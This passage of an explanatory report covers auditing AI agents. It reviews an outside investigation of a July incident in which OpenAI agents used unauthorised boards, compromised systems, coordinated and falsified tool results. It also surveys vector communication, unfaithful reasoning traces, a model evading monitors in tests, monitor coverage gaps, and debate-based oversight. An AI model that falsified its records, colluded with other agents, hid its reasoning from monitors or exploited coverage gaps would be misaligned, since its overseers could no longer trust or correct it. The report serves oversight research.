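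That is not much better than the 20 per cent that keyword searches found in the BART lawsuit. For the third visit, OpenAI instead searched for the board's location, which appeared in the transcript of any agent that had used the board, and found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The BART lawyers had no single term that every relevant document was certain to contain, and an auditor looking for dishonesty, rather than for users of a particular board, usually won't have one either.

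The larger set of transcripts changed the findings. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' teamwork was. With nearly all the transcripts, they could follow a project from one agent to the next and see which agents had instructed which others. Only then did they also learn that agents had falsified some of the tool results in their transcripts. If OpenAI had not invited them back a third time, they would have published a report that missed this and was based on less than a third of the activity.

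The test covers only messages on the board, so it cannot detect an agent that took part without writing one. Agents also communicated through other channels. The investigators' searches suggested that these channels contained only a small minority of the relevant communication, but the investigators could not check this by sampling because they had no full copy of the channels' contents.

### Whether six days was enough

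In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) considered the investigation far more revealing than OpenAI's own report, which he thought mostly confirmed what people already knew. Other readers objected to the limits OpenAI had set. The investigation covered only seven questions and events up to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised boards in training since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after the July cutoff. The questions did not cover how training had led to the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

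The terms also fell well short of what METR had asked for in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR wanted outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators got the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts. They could not run the research model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred even its own researchers from accessing it.

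Critics also questioned how independent the investigation was. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they depended on OpenAI for data, computing credits and each new invitation. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they mark in the text. They also say that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

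Several critics objected most strongly to the use of Sol, and some asked why the investigators had not used another company's model. Wijk and colleagues do not discuss that option. They defend using AI in general, saying that a similar investigation without it would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They also concede that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the models' mistakes.

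The defence is convincing for three people with six days, but weaker as a claim about what a larger team could do with more time. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens, 225 readers, as many as Verizon used, could read them all in under eight weeks. At five million tokens each, the same readers would need about nine months. They would have to understand hacking, which few lawyers do, and if they were as unreliable as Verizon's readers, they would miss a lot. But a company that planned to spend months on an incident could pay for much more human reading than this investigation had.

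A smaller team could also check the models instead of replacing them. Ten people could read 20 randomly chosen transcripts of a million tokens each in less than three weeks and compare their conclusions with Sol's. If they found no serious misrepresentation, they could be 95 per cent confident that Sol had seriously misrepresented no more than about 15 per cent of the transcripts in the whole set. This limit is loose, but the investigation produced no such figure for any of Sol's judgements about motives or deception.

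### More records and more access

In September, engineers at the startup Parse and several other researchers reported finding nearly a million public web links that OpenAI's agents created between 9 and 13 July, according to DT Next's *How OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*. They searched the open internet, without access to OpenAI. OpenAI said the activity was consistent with what it was already investigating. The links don't contradict the completeness test, which measured only how many of the board's authors were in the set, but they show how much text the agents had left elsewhere.

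Under a different arrangement, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but worked under escort and on computers that never left the building. They examined the company's monitoring system rather than the July attack and found several weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, so outsiders are even less able to judge this work than the July investigation.

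The researchers also estimated that the monitor could cover only about 75 to 94 per cent of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as powerful, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. OpenAI's March figure of more than 99.9 per cent applied only to coding agents. The new estimate describes the system as of 21 July, before OpenAI had finished expanding it. Investigators would have had to find any misconduct in the remaining traffic some other way.

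OpenAI is still reviewing the July records itself. It told reporters in September that it was starting with the most serious incidents, and that checking each case and notifying the affected organisations would take months.

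## Reasoning and messages that are not in words

The investigators at OpenAI could eventually understand the agents' shorthand because the agents had written out the reasoning behind it. Agents can also exchange vectors, the lists of numbers that models compute with. If the agents in July had done that, no person could have read the messages on the board.

### What a sentence leaves out

Zhou and colleagues argue that words suit people better than they suit models. Inside a model, a situation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a slight change of meaning can be a slight move. A message is a string of items from a fixed vocabulary. They write the step from an internal state h to a message as a function f, and the receiver's attempt to reverse it as f⁻¹. The error in one exchange is

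δ = ‖h − f⁻¹(f(h))‖

This is rarely zero, because different states can produce the same message. The researchers also blame training. Models learn to predict the next token in a single stream of text, a task that doesn't require them to track several agents with separate roles.

The paper contains no experiments, and its standard is stricter than most tasks require. The leader in the chair order needed to know that the delivery charge was a guess, but it didn't need to reconstruct the searcher's whole internal state. The searcher could have said the charge was a guess in a few words, but didn't. A vector might have included that doubt without the searcher having to mention it.

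How much is lost when a model's vectors are put into words probably varies from message to message. In a student hackathon project, *Investigating Internal Representations of Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Niwas, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model draft an offer for second-hand goods and another copy comment on it. They compared the second copy's internal state when it read the offer as text with its state when it received the first copy's vectors. On a scale where zero means no difference, the gap was 0.07 for a bicycle and around 0.2 for an electronics listing, but a few examples can't show which is typical.

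Zhou and colleagues concede that natural language has "irreplaceable advantages" for people who debug and monitor agents. They suggest that agents could exchange vectors and keep words as a separate interface for people. This design would need a reliable way to turn vectors into text, which they list as an open problem.

### How one model passes its memory to another

As a Transformer processes text, it stores two vectors for each token at each layer, a key and a value. The model uses the keys to find earlier tokens relevant to the current one, and the values hold the information it takes from them. Together, the keys and values form the KV cache, the model's working memory of the text.

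Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, built a system in which one model, the Sharer, adds to the cache of another, the Receiver:

1. Both models read the same question and build their own caches.
2. Software matches the two models' tokens, since they may split the text differently. It also pairs their layers, starting from the last and working backwards.
3. At each layer, a neural network called a fuser combines the two caches and adds the result to the Receiver's.
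4. A gate at each layer allows or blocks the addition, depending on whether it helped during training.
5. The Receiver writes its answer using the fused cache.

Training changes only the fusers and gates, not the two models. For comparison, the researchers also had the Sharer write the Receiver a message about the question. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly when a Sharer with 0.5 billion parameters helped a Receiver with 0.6 billion.

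| Test | Receiver alone | Sharer alone | Written message | Fused cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 35.5% | 38.4% | 41.0% | 42.9% |
| Questions based on science facts | 39.2% | 45.6% | 44.0% | 52.6% |
| Harder science questions | 41.0% | 42.1% | 49.5% | 54.5% |
| Knowledge questions in Chinese | 32.0% | 40.2% | 35.9% | 41.8% |

On the general-knowledge test, the written message averaged 80 tokens and took the Sharer 1.3 seconds to write, out of a total of 1.6 seconds per question. Fusing the caches instead took 0.09 seconds and reduced the total to 0.45 seconds. A person could have read the message in about 15 seconds.

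The models are very small, and the tests are multiple-choice, so a model can get many answers right by guessing. The trained parts have 478 million parameters, nearly as many as the Receiver. The results show that the method works, but not that it would help the much larger models that companies use as agents.

Fu and colleagues also found cases in which the Sharer misunderstood a question and its cache led the Receiver to a wrong answer. If the Sharer had written a message, someone investigating the error could have found the misunderstanding by reading it. Fu and colleagues mention privacy as a possible advantage of the method, because models could cooperate without exposing the content as text, but this would also hide the content from an auditor.

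A model can reason in vectors as well as send them. Normally it converts its last-layer vector into a token at each step, then reads the token back in. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a fixed matrix instead converts the vector into a form the model can take directly as its next input. After up to 80 such steps, the agent passes its whole cache to the next agent. In a team of a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, only the solver writes text. The system needs no extra training, but all the agents must have the same layer structure.

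The main benefit of these teams is speed. They were about four times as fast as similar teams whose members wrote to each other, and produced 71 to 84 per cent fewer tokens, depending on how the researchers organised them. Zou and colleagues' detailed results suggest smaller gains in accuracy than the averages they report. The differences they list for the main family of models average about 1.5 percentage points for teams arranged in a chain and 0.8 for teams of specialists reporting to a summariser, while their reported averages are 2.8 and 4.6 per cent.

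On one set of 30 competition mathematics problems, a chain of four agents wrote about 38,600 tokens per problem when they used text and 9,000 when they used vectors. The vector team solved 17 problems and the text team 16. A person could read the vector team's output for one problem in 28 minutes instead of two hours, so the inspection share would roughly quadruple for the same reading time, but they would see only the solver's work. The total T counts tokens, so it leaves out reasoning in vectors. This missing reasoning lowers c in the formula recall = c × a × d, because a mistake by the planner may leave no sign in the text.

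### Capacity is not information used

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 4,096 × 16, or 65,536 bits, which is the most that about 3,900 such tokens could carry.

Neither figure measures how much information a message contains. At one bit per character, an English token carries about 4.5 bits, roughly a quarter of its capacity. Vectors probably use a far smaller fraction of theirs. A model computes its vectors V from the text X it has read, using weights that stay the same from one message to the next. If the computation involves no randomness, the vectors can't vary more than the text does:

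H(V) ≤ H(X)

A prompt of 200 tokens contains about 900 bits, so the vectors computed from it contain at most about 900 bits, however many numbers make them up. They give a second copy of the model no new information in Shannon's sense if it has read the same prompt, because it could compute the vectors itself. Sending them can still save the copy that computation. A different model can also get some information from them about what the sender learned in training.

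The receiver also may not use all the information in the vectors. It will probably act the same way on two vectors that differ only in their last digits. In tests by Zou and colleagues, accuracy peaked at around 40 to 80 vector steps and then levelled off or fell, which would be surprising if each extra vector delivered thousands of useful bits. Fu and colleagues measured the effective rank of the Receiver's cache, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its vectors vary. Fusion raised it only from 388 to 395 for keys and from 532 to 560 for values.

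Capacity still matters to an auditor who suspects that agents are hiding something, because it limits how much they could hide. Ordinary English with 65,536 bits of information runs to about 11,000 words, or 46 minutes of reading. Most vectors contain much less than this, but the auditor can't assume that every vector does.

### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

Keeping the reasoning in words doesn't guarantee that the words reflect the computation. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models settle on an answer before their chains of thought reach it. They gave nine open models seven sets of reasoning problems and split each chain of thought into steps. At the end of each step, they used the logit lens, which passes a vector from inside the model through the model's own output layer to turn it into word probabilities. They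 counted the model as having settled if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3.

They then checked whether the text had stated the correct answer by that step. For a chain of N steps, where pₜ is the probability at step t and aₜ is true if the answer has already appeared in the text,

agreement = (number of steps at which "pₜ > 0.3" and aₜ are both true or both false) / N

Suppose a model settles on the answer at step 2 of a ten-step chain but first writes it at step 10. The two measures match only at steps 1 and 10, so agreement is 20 per cent.

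Average agreement was 61.9 per cent. The researchers sorted about 168,000 mismatches into overlapping categories, and 58.0 per cent were steps in which the model kept writing after its answer had settled. To test whether such steps mattered, they replaced the text with unrelated text, and final accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points.

Low agreement isn't always a fault, since a mathematician who guesses an answer and then checks it would also score badly. The method may also have misread some models' answers. On one test of expert knowledge, agreement was about 90 per cent for the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but 19 per cent for the version with 14 billion. Models from the same family are unlikely to reason so differently. The replacement test is stronger evidence because it measured what happened when the text changed.

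If many steps don't affect the answer, a person could in principle skip them and save hours of reading. But these steps look like ordinary reasoning, and finding them requires access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of OpenAI or Anthropic don't have.

### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

Timing doesn't show whether the reasoning is sound. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examines soundness using artificial mathematics problems in which software can check every step. One problem is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh, given the number of manatees in each marsh and the number of each organ in a manatee. The software checks whether the model defined the quantities each step needs and used the right ones, whether the arithmetic is correct, and whether the trace ends with the quantity in the question.

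The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems of up to 23. The models saw only valid traces in training and had no incentive to conceal anything. On problems like those in training, correct answers nearly always had valid traces. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of correct answers had invalid traces.

More than half of those invalid traces passed the checks on form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. In the manatee problem, for example, two quantities both equal 21, so a trace that uses the wrong one still has correct sums. To find the mistake, a reader would have to work out which quantity the step should have used.

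The researchers also trained models on faulty traces paired with correct answers. Some traces came from unrelated problems, and others had part of their text shuffled. These models wrote no valid traces. The table shows how often their answers were correct.

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10 per cent shuffled | 99.9% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
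| 30 per cent shuffled | 98.6% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From unrelated problems | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15 per cent, so the models trained on unrelated traces learned almost nothing that worked on longer problems. Even on familiar problems, they did well mainly on the short ones. But lightly shuffling the traces did no measurable harm, so a trace can help a model reach the right answer without being a valid argument for it.

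Puduppully and colleagues note that an invalid trace doesn't prove the model failed to reason internally, and that they did not measure faithfulness. Their models are also tiny and solve only one kind of problem. They cite the investigation of the July incident as an example of research that relies on agents' reasoning being informative. Much of what the investigators found about the agents' actions also appears in tool calls and messages, so unreliable written reasoning would mainly undermine their conclusions about the agents' motives.

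### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The accompanying technical report describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

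The findings come largely from tests of that kind. OpenAI saw no sign that the model was hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that Astra can't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems. This fits the argument by Korbak and colleagues that models have to do difficult reasoning in the text. OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

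Part of Astra's reasoning may also take place outside the text. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, describes reports that OpenAI used a design called recurrent depth, or a looped Transformer, in which the model passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. If a 60-layer model runs 20 of its layers four times, each token passes through 120 layers, so the model can do twice as many steps in sequence without writing anything down. Kahn says studies have found that looped models can match standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

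OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to such design changes. He and several colleagues said the reports had caused undue alarm, because OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI's safety overview does not say how much, if any, of the fall in monitorability comes from the looping.

### Keep the words or require readable plans

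Some researchers want developers to keep reasoning and messages in words. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if the reports about Astra were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Kahn found that several experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. He asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with detailed technical specifications.

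Keeping reasoning and messages in words can still help auditors, even though people read so little of the text. The investigators of the July incident could choose which passages to open, and they could compare what a model told them with the original. They could not have done either with vectors.

The researcher Eric Drexler, by contrast, would accept unreadable exchanges while models develop proposals and test them against predictions, because natural language is inadequate for much design and analysis even among people. He agrees that human language doesn't guarantee that people will understand a message, and he sees strong advantages in vectors. Plans of action, however, are interpretable at a basic level because they call for concrete actions. Drexler wants evaluation to favour proposals with clear explanations that stand up to scrutiny.

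If each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform submitted one 500-token plan an hour, 790 people could read all the plans. Reading everything the agents write, at 20 tokens a second each, would take 113,000 people. Claude Code's users also reject plans more often than permission prompts, which suggests that people pay more attention to plans.

Drexler's approach works best when someone can test a plan without knowing how the models produced it. A plan to buy 400 chairs for $4,540 is easy to test, because the organiser can phone Supplier B and ask about delivery. But if an agent had a hidden reason for recommending Supplier B, a readable plan might not reveal it. An agent can also depart from an approved plan, so someone would have to compare its actions with the plan. After an incident, investigators would have the plans and the action logs but no record of the discussion that led to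 them.

For agents that work for hours with access to real systems, keeping reasoning and messages in words looks like the better choice for now. The experiments with vectors saved about a second per message in one case and gained a point or two of accuracy in the other, which are small benefits compared with losing the written record. That could change if vectors make large models much more capable, because companies that kept to words would fall behind. Drexler's approach is easier to defend for work such as designing a bridge, where engineers can check the result independently.

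### Translating vectors into text

A good translator would let agents exchange vectors while people read a text version. Drexler expects that capable models could learn to interpret and explain messages between other systems, but thinks it would be unwise to rely on this.

The system built by Zou and colleagues has a "debug mode" in which each agent writes text alongside its vectors. They examined 100 of these texts by hand. When the agents' final answer was right, 77 of 80 texts were correct, and when it was wrong, 18 of 20 contained errors. They conclude that the text is a reliable guide to the vectors. But the agent writes the text separately, from the same prompt and memory, rather than translating its vectors. A problem hard enough to cause a mistake in the vectors will often cause one in the text too, so the text's correctness could match the final answer's this often even if the text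 left out what was in the vectors.

Other methods start from the vectors. The logit lens shows which words a vector favours. Patchscopes inserts the vector into a separate prompt and has a model describe what it represents. Li and colleagues used both methods to judge whether a model had settled on its answer, and the two gave the same result for about 75 per cent of steps. In nearly all the other steps, only Patchscopes counted the answer as settled. A question such as "Did the searcher confirm the delivery charge?" is harder to answer, and a fluent but wrong translation could mislead a reader who cannot read the original.

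People would also have to read the translations. A model with 30 layers that reads a 200-token prompt stores 200 × 30 × 2, or 12,000 vectors. If software described each vector in 20 tokens, the descriptions would total 240,000 tokens and take more than 12 hours to read, compared with about 15 seconds for each written message in Fu and colleagues' general-knowledge test. In practice, another model would have to select or summarise the descriptions, and it could leave out an important one.

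Activation probes like those in OpenAI's monitoring system avoid this by giving each vector a score instead of a description. They can scan everything, but only for patterns their developers trained them to recognise. A person who receives an alert still needs something readable to judge whether the alert is false.

Researchers could test a translator by telling the sending agent in half of the runs that a delivery charge is only an estimate, and in the other half that the supplier has confirmed it. People who read only the translations would then guess whether the charge was estimated or confirmed. If they did no better than chance, the translator would be losing the kind of doubt that the searcher left out of its message.

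## Debate and other designs that reduce what a person must read

Summaries, monitors and translators work on text that agents have already written. Other designs change how models present their work, so a person can reach a verdict after reading very little of it. In debate, the best known, two models argue for different answers to a question and a person decides which one wins.

### One path through a million claims

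In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two models receive a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks a winner. The debate is zero-sum, so training rewards each model for exposing the other's mistakes. After training, a model can answer questions without a debate. To save people's time, Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict the judges' verdicts and decide most debates.

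In one example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can now check that one fact without reading a list of each place's beaches and weather. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she should have started with her best answer.

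Debate saves more reading as the argument gets larger. Suppose an answer rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level then has a million claims, which at 20 tokens each would take about 1,050 hours to read. In a debate, the opponent disputes one of the first ten claims, then one of the ten beneath it, and after six choices reaches a single claim that the judge can check. Even if the judge reads all ten claims at every level, that is only 60 claims, which take about four minutes to read.

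Debaters can narrow down a disagreement about a count in the same way. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She must also say how many are in the lower half, which fixes her figure for the upper half. Bob points to the half where her figure is wrong, and they split that half again. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

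Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. They treat an argument as a circuit of s simple logical operations, each with two inputs. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other points to one that is wrong. The judge reads the pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, then the disputed result and its two inputs:

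bits read ≤ log₂ s + 3

If an answer is right only when all one million bottom claims are true, combining them takes 999,999 operations and the judge reads about 23 bits. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge can use a single bit without explanation. A person needs words and context to understand a disputed claim, so four minutes is a more realistic figure than 23 bits.

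### What the judge depends on

Irving and colleagues' central assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the million-claim argument, this requires the honest debater to recognise the false claim at each of the six levels. If it chooses correctly with probability 0.9 each time, its probability of reaching the false claim at the bottom is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. If it guesses, the probability is one in a million. The claims at each level must also support the one above, and the judge must judge the last one correctly. In the formula recall = *c* × *a* × *d*, a good opponent can bring *a* close to 1 while the judge reads almost nothing, but *d* still depends on the judge.

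The evidence that debaters cite must also be genuine. Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The debaters could reveal pixels but not alter them, and the judge was a small image classifier, not a person. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent when it saw four. In an audit of agents, the equivalent of a pixel is a log entry that agents can't edit. Some agents in the July incident falsified tool results in their own transcripts, so a debater could have quoted those transcripts accurately and still misled the judge.

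Debate also works only if the debaters compete. If two copies of a model cooperate, as hundreds of agents did in July, they might not point out each other's false claims. Rewarding only one winner discourages this, but a judge who sees only the debate would have trouble telling whether they were cooperating anyway.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false conclusion without either side being able to find the mistake.

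For example, a computer can quickly show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals, and says that none contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to say which. No known method is fast enough to do that for a product of two large primes.

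The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct proof. In either case, nearly every step the judge checks is right. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might detect the trick with factors, because the two arguments look so different, but they found no such difference in the physics debates. They concluded that people might be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws.

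One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. For a program, the debaters would have to document how and why every part works, which would give up much of the efficiency that makes debate attractive.

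*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that a hidden flaw counts against the debater who made the argument. A prover breaks the question into smaller claims, and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person judges the last one. The prover earns a reward when the estimator was wrong in the direction the prover named.

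Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover bets that one of them is true, it gains 0.1 when it is right and loses 0.9 when it is wrong, so its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The estimator can still reject the conclusion without finding the flaw, because its probabilities allow for one false claim among the ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover.

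The proof that an honest prover can win assumes that the prover knows the right answer to every smaller claim that comes up and that the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, when the answer to each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4. A conclusion that requires ten claims to all be true has a ρ of 10.

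Stability in the chair order would depend on the other suppliers' prices. A wrong guess about a $60 delivery charge wouldn't change the recommendation if the next cheapest supplier charged $5,200, but one small error could change it if that supplier charged $4,550.

An honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels. With six levels, that is about one in 16,000 when ρ is 4 and one in ten million when ρ is 10. As this reward shrinks, the estimator needs more computation to keep a dishonest prover from earning as much. The bound on that computation also contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims per level. For ten claims, this factor is about a billion. These are worst-case limits, and training might need far less computation. But the method looks least promising for arguments in which all million claims must hold, and those are also the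 arguments where debate seemed to save the most reading.

A prover with a correct but unstable argument may lose, so the method can reject good work but is much less likely to accept bad work. Three other researchers found an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the proof and fixed it for a revised version in July 2026. The paper reports no experiments, and the theorem doesn't show how often real arguments are stable enough.

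Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe how debate might work in code review. In ordinary debate, a model criticising a large pull request could narrow the dispute to which version of a library the company's servers run, which a person can check quickly. But the critic cannot point out a bug that neither model can find. Under the new rules, the model that wrote the program would have to provide enough tests that together made its claims convincing, even if no single test settled the matter.

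### How well human judges do

The newest experiments, from October 2026, suggest that debate modestly helps human judges and that skilful presentation can mislead them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and gave them pairs of claims about little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. One group chose a claim, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate took about two and a half minutes to read. For another group, a single model argued for one of the claims.

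| What judges saw and did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One model argued for one claim | 51% | 49% |
| Debate, then a verdict on the same question | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, then a verdict on a related question | 51% | 58% |
| Debate, with the judges' verdicts combined by vote | 43% | 63% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The rise from 41 to 58 per cent and both gains from voting are statistically significant. The voting figures reuse verdicts from judges in the debate and group-discussion conditions, so they aren't separate experiments. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63 per cent before the discussion and 62 per cent after.

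The main result is weaker than it looks. The percentages imply that only 92 people judged the same question they had read about, so the margin of error on their score of 58 per cent is about ten points either way. Guessing between two claims is right half the time, so these judges may have done no better than chance after the debate. Their starting score of 41 per cent was also unusually low, and people who score 41 per cent by guessing will tend to score closer to 50 if they guess again, whatever they read in between.

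Judges' confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right, unlike in the last of the Microsoft studies. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61 per cent of the verdicts after a debate were right. Judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 in 28 per cent of verdicts, and three quarters of those were right. An organisation could act on the confident verdicts and examine the rest more closely, although a quarter of the verdicts it acted on would still be wrong.

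Replacing the human judges with weaker models gave mixed results. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no beliefs beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. These results matter because, in the original proposal, a model would judge most of the debates.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style alone can change a verdict. Two models debated who was guilty in a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or exploit people's attachment to the first thing they hear. Each of 369 participants judged one debate without having read the story. The rewriting moved verdicts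 towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

Ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six models. But only 30 per cent of participants could identify which side had the manipulated arguments, so most judges could not have corrected for them.

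Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because the experiment used only four stories. That side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, and the two in which it spoke first may have been easier. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other reasons. Asking judges to look for such evidence might help, but the study didn't test this.

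According to Carro and colleagues, earlier experiments also had mixed results. Short debates about a long text didn't help judges who lacked full access to the information. Debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't see. That setting is closest to an audit in which two models have read a two-million-token transcript and the person hasn't.

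### Messages small enough to check in advance

A judge who can be misled by style might be safer reading less. In 2018, the researcher William Saunders described an extreme version of this idea, which he called low-bandwidth oversight. It is a form of amplification, a proposal by Christiano in which a human overseer splits a task into parts, gives them to assistants that act like copies of the overseer, and combines their answers.

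In the high-bandwidth version, the overseer might spend between 15 minutes and a day on a request and read whatever they like. Some inputs, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, could corrupt an overseer, and one corrupted copy could then pass the attack to others. In the low-bandwidth version, each overseer sees only a message from a small, fixed set, so researchers could in principle check that no possible message leads to a harmful response before using the system.

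Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word messages and more than 10³⁰ possible eight-word messages. At one second per message, a person would need about 14 working years to check 10⁸ messages, so even the smaller set would require a large team or help from software, and nobody could check the larger one message by message.

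Cutting a task into pieces this small removes most of what makes a human overseer useful. Someone who sees two words at a time can't translate a sentence well, because the right translation of those words depends on the rest of the sentence. People also rely on knowledge they can't state as rules, such as a feeling that an explanation is odd. Saunders points out that a table of stored responses could replace an overseer who only sees messages from a fixed set. The method therefore works only for tasks that people can turn into explicit steps in advance.

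Some tasks are easier to check in small pieces than they first appear. In a game that Christiano played, two debaters argued about what was in an image. One might say that it was a cat because it had pointed ears, then that an ear's edges met at an angle of 60 degrees, and so on until they disagreed about one pixel and the judge looked at it. But only someone who compared two agents' instructions could see the rounding error in the invoicing task. An overseer who saw two words from each set of instructions would have no reason to suspect a conflict, unless whoever divided up the task had already thought to ask about it.

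### Models that mark their own reasoning

A developer can train a model to mark the parts worth reading instead of cutting its messages down. Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) did this with two small open models in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*. They interrupted each model's reasoning after every step and made it answer immediately. Wherever the answer had changed, they inserted the new one into the chain of thought after a special marker, then trained the model on the edited reasoning. Two other markers show whether the model is about to continue reasoning or stop. An overseer can also insert these markers to control which it does, although on mathematics problems an inserted "continue" marker worked only about a third of the time.

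The training did not reduce accuracy. On competition mathematics, one model's score rose from 62.5 to 69.2 per cent and the other's from 54.4 to 56.7. Cui and colleagues then trained another model to oversee the reasoning and stop it when it had already reached the right answer or was making no progress. This overseer needed only the sequence of marked answers and the number of lines between them, and it cut wasted tokens by up to half.

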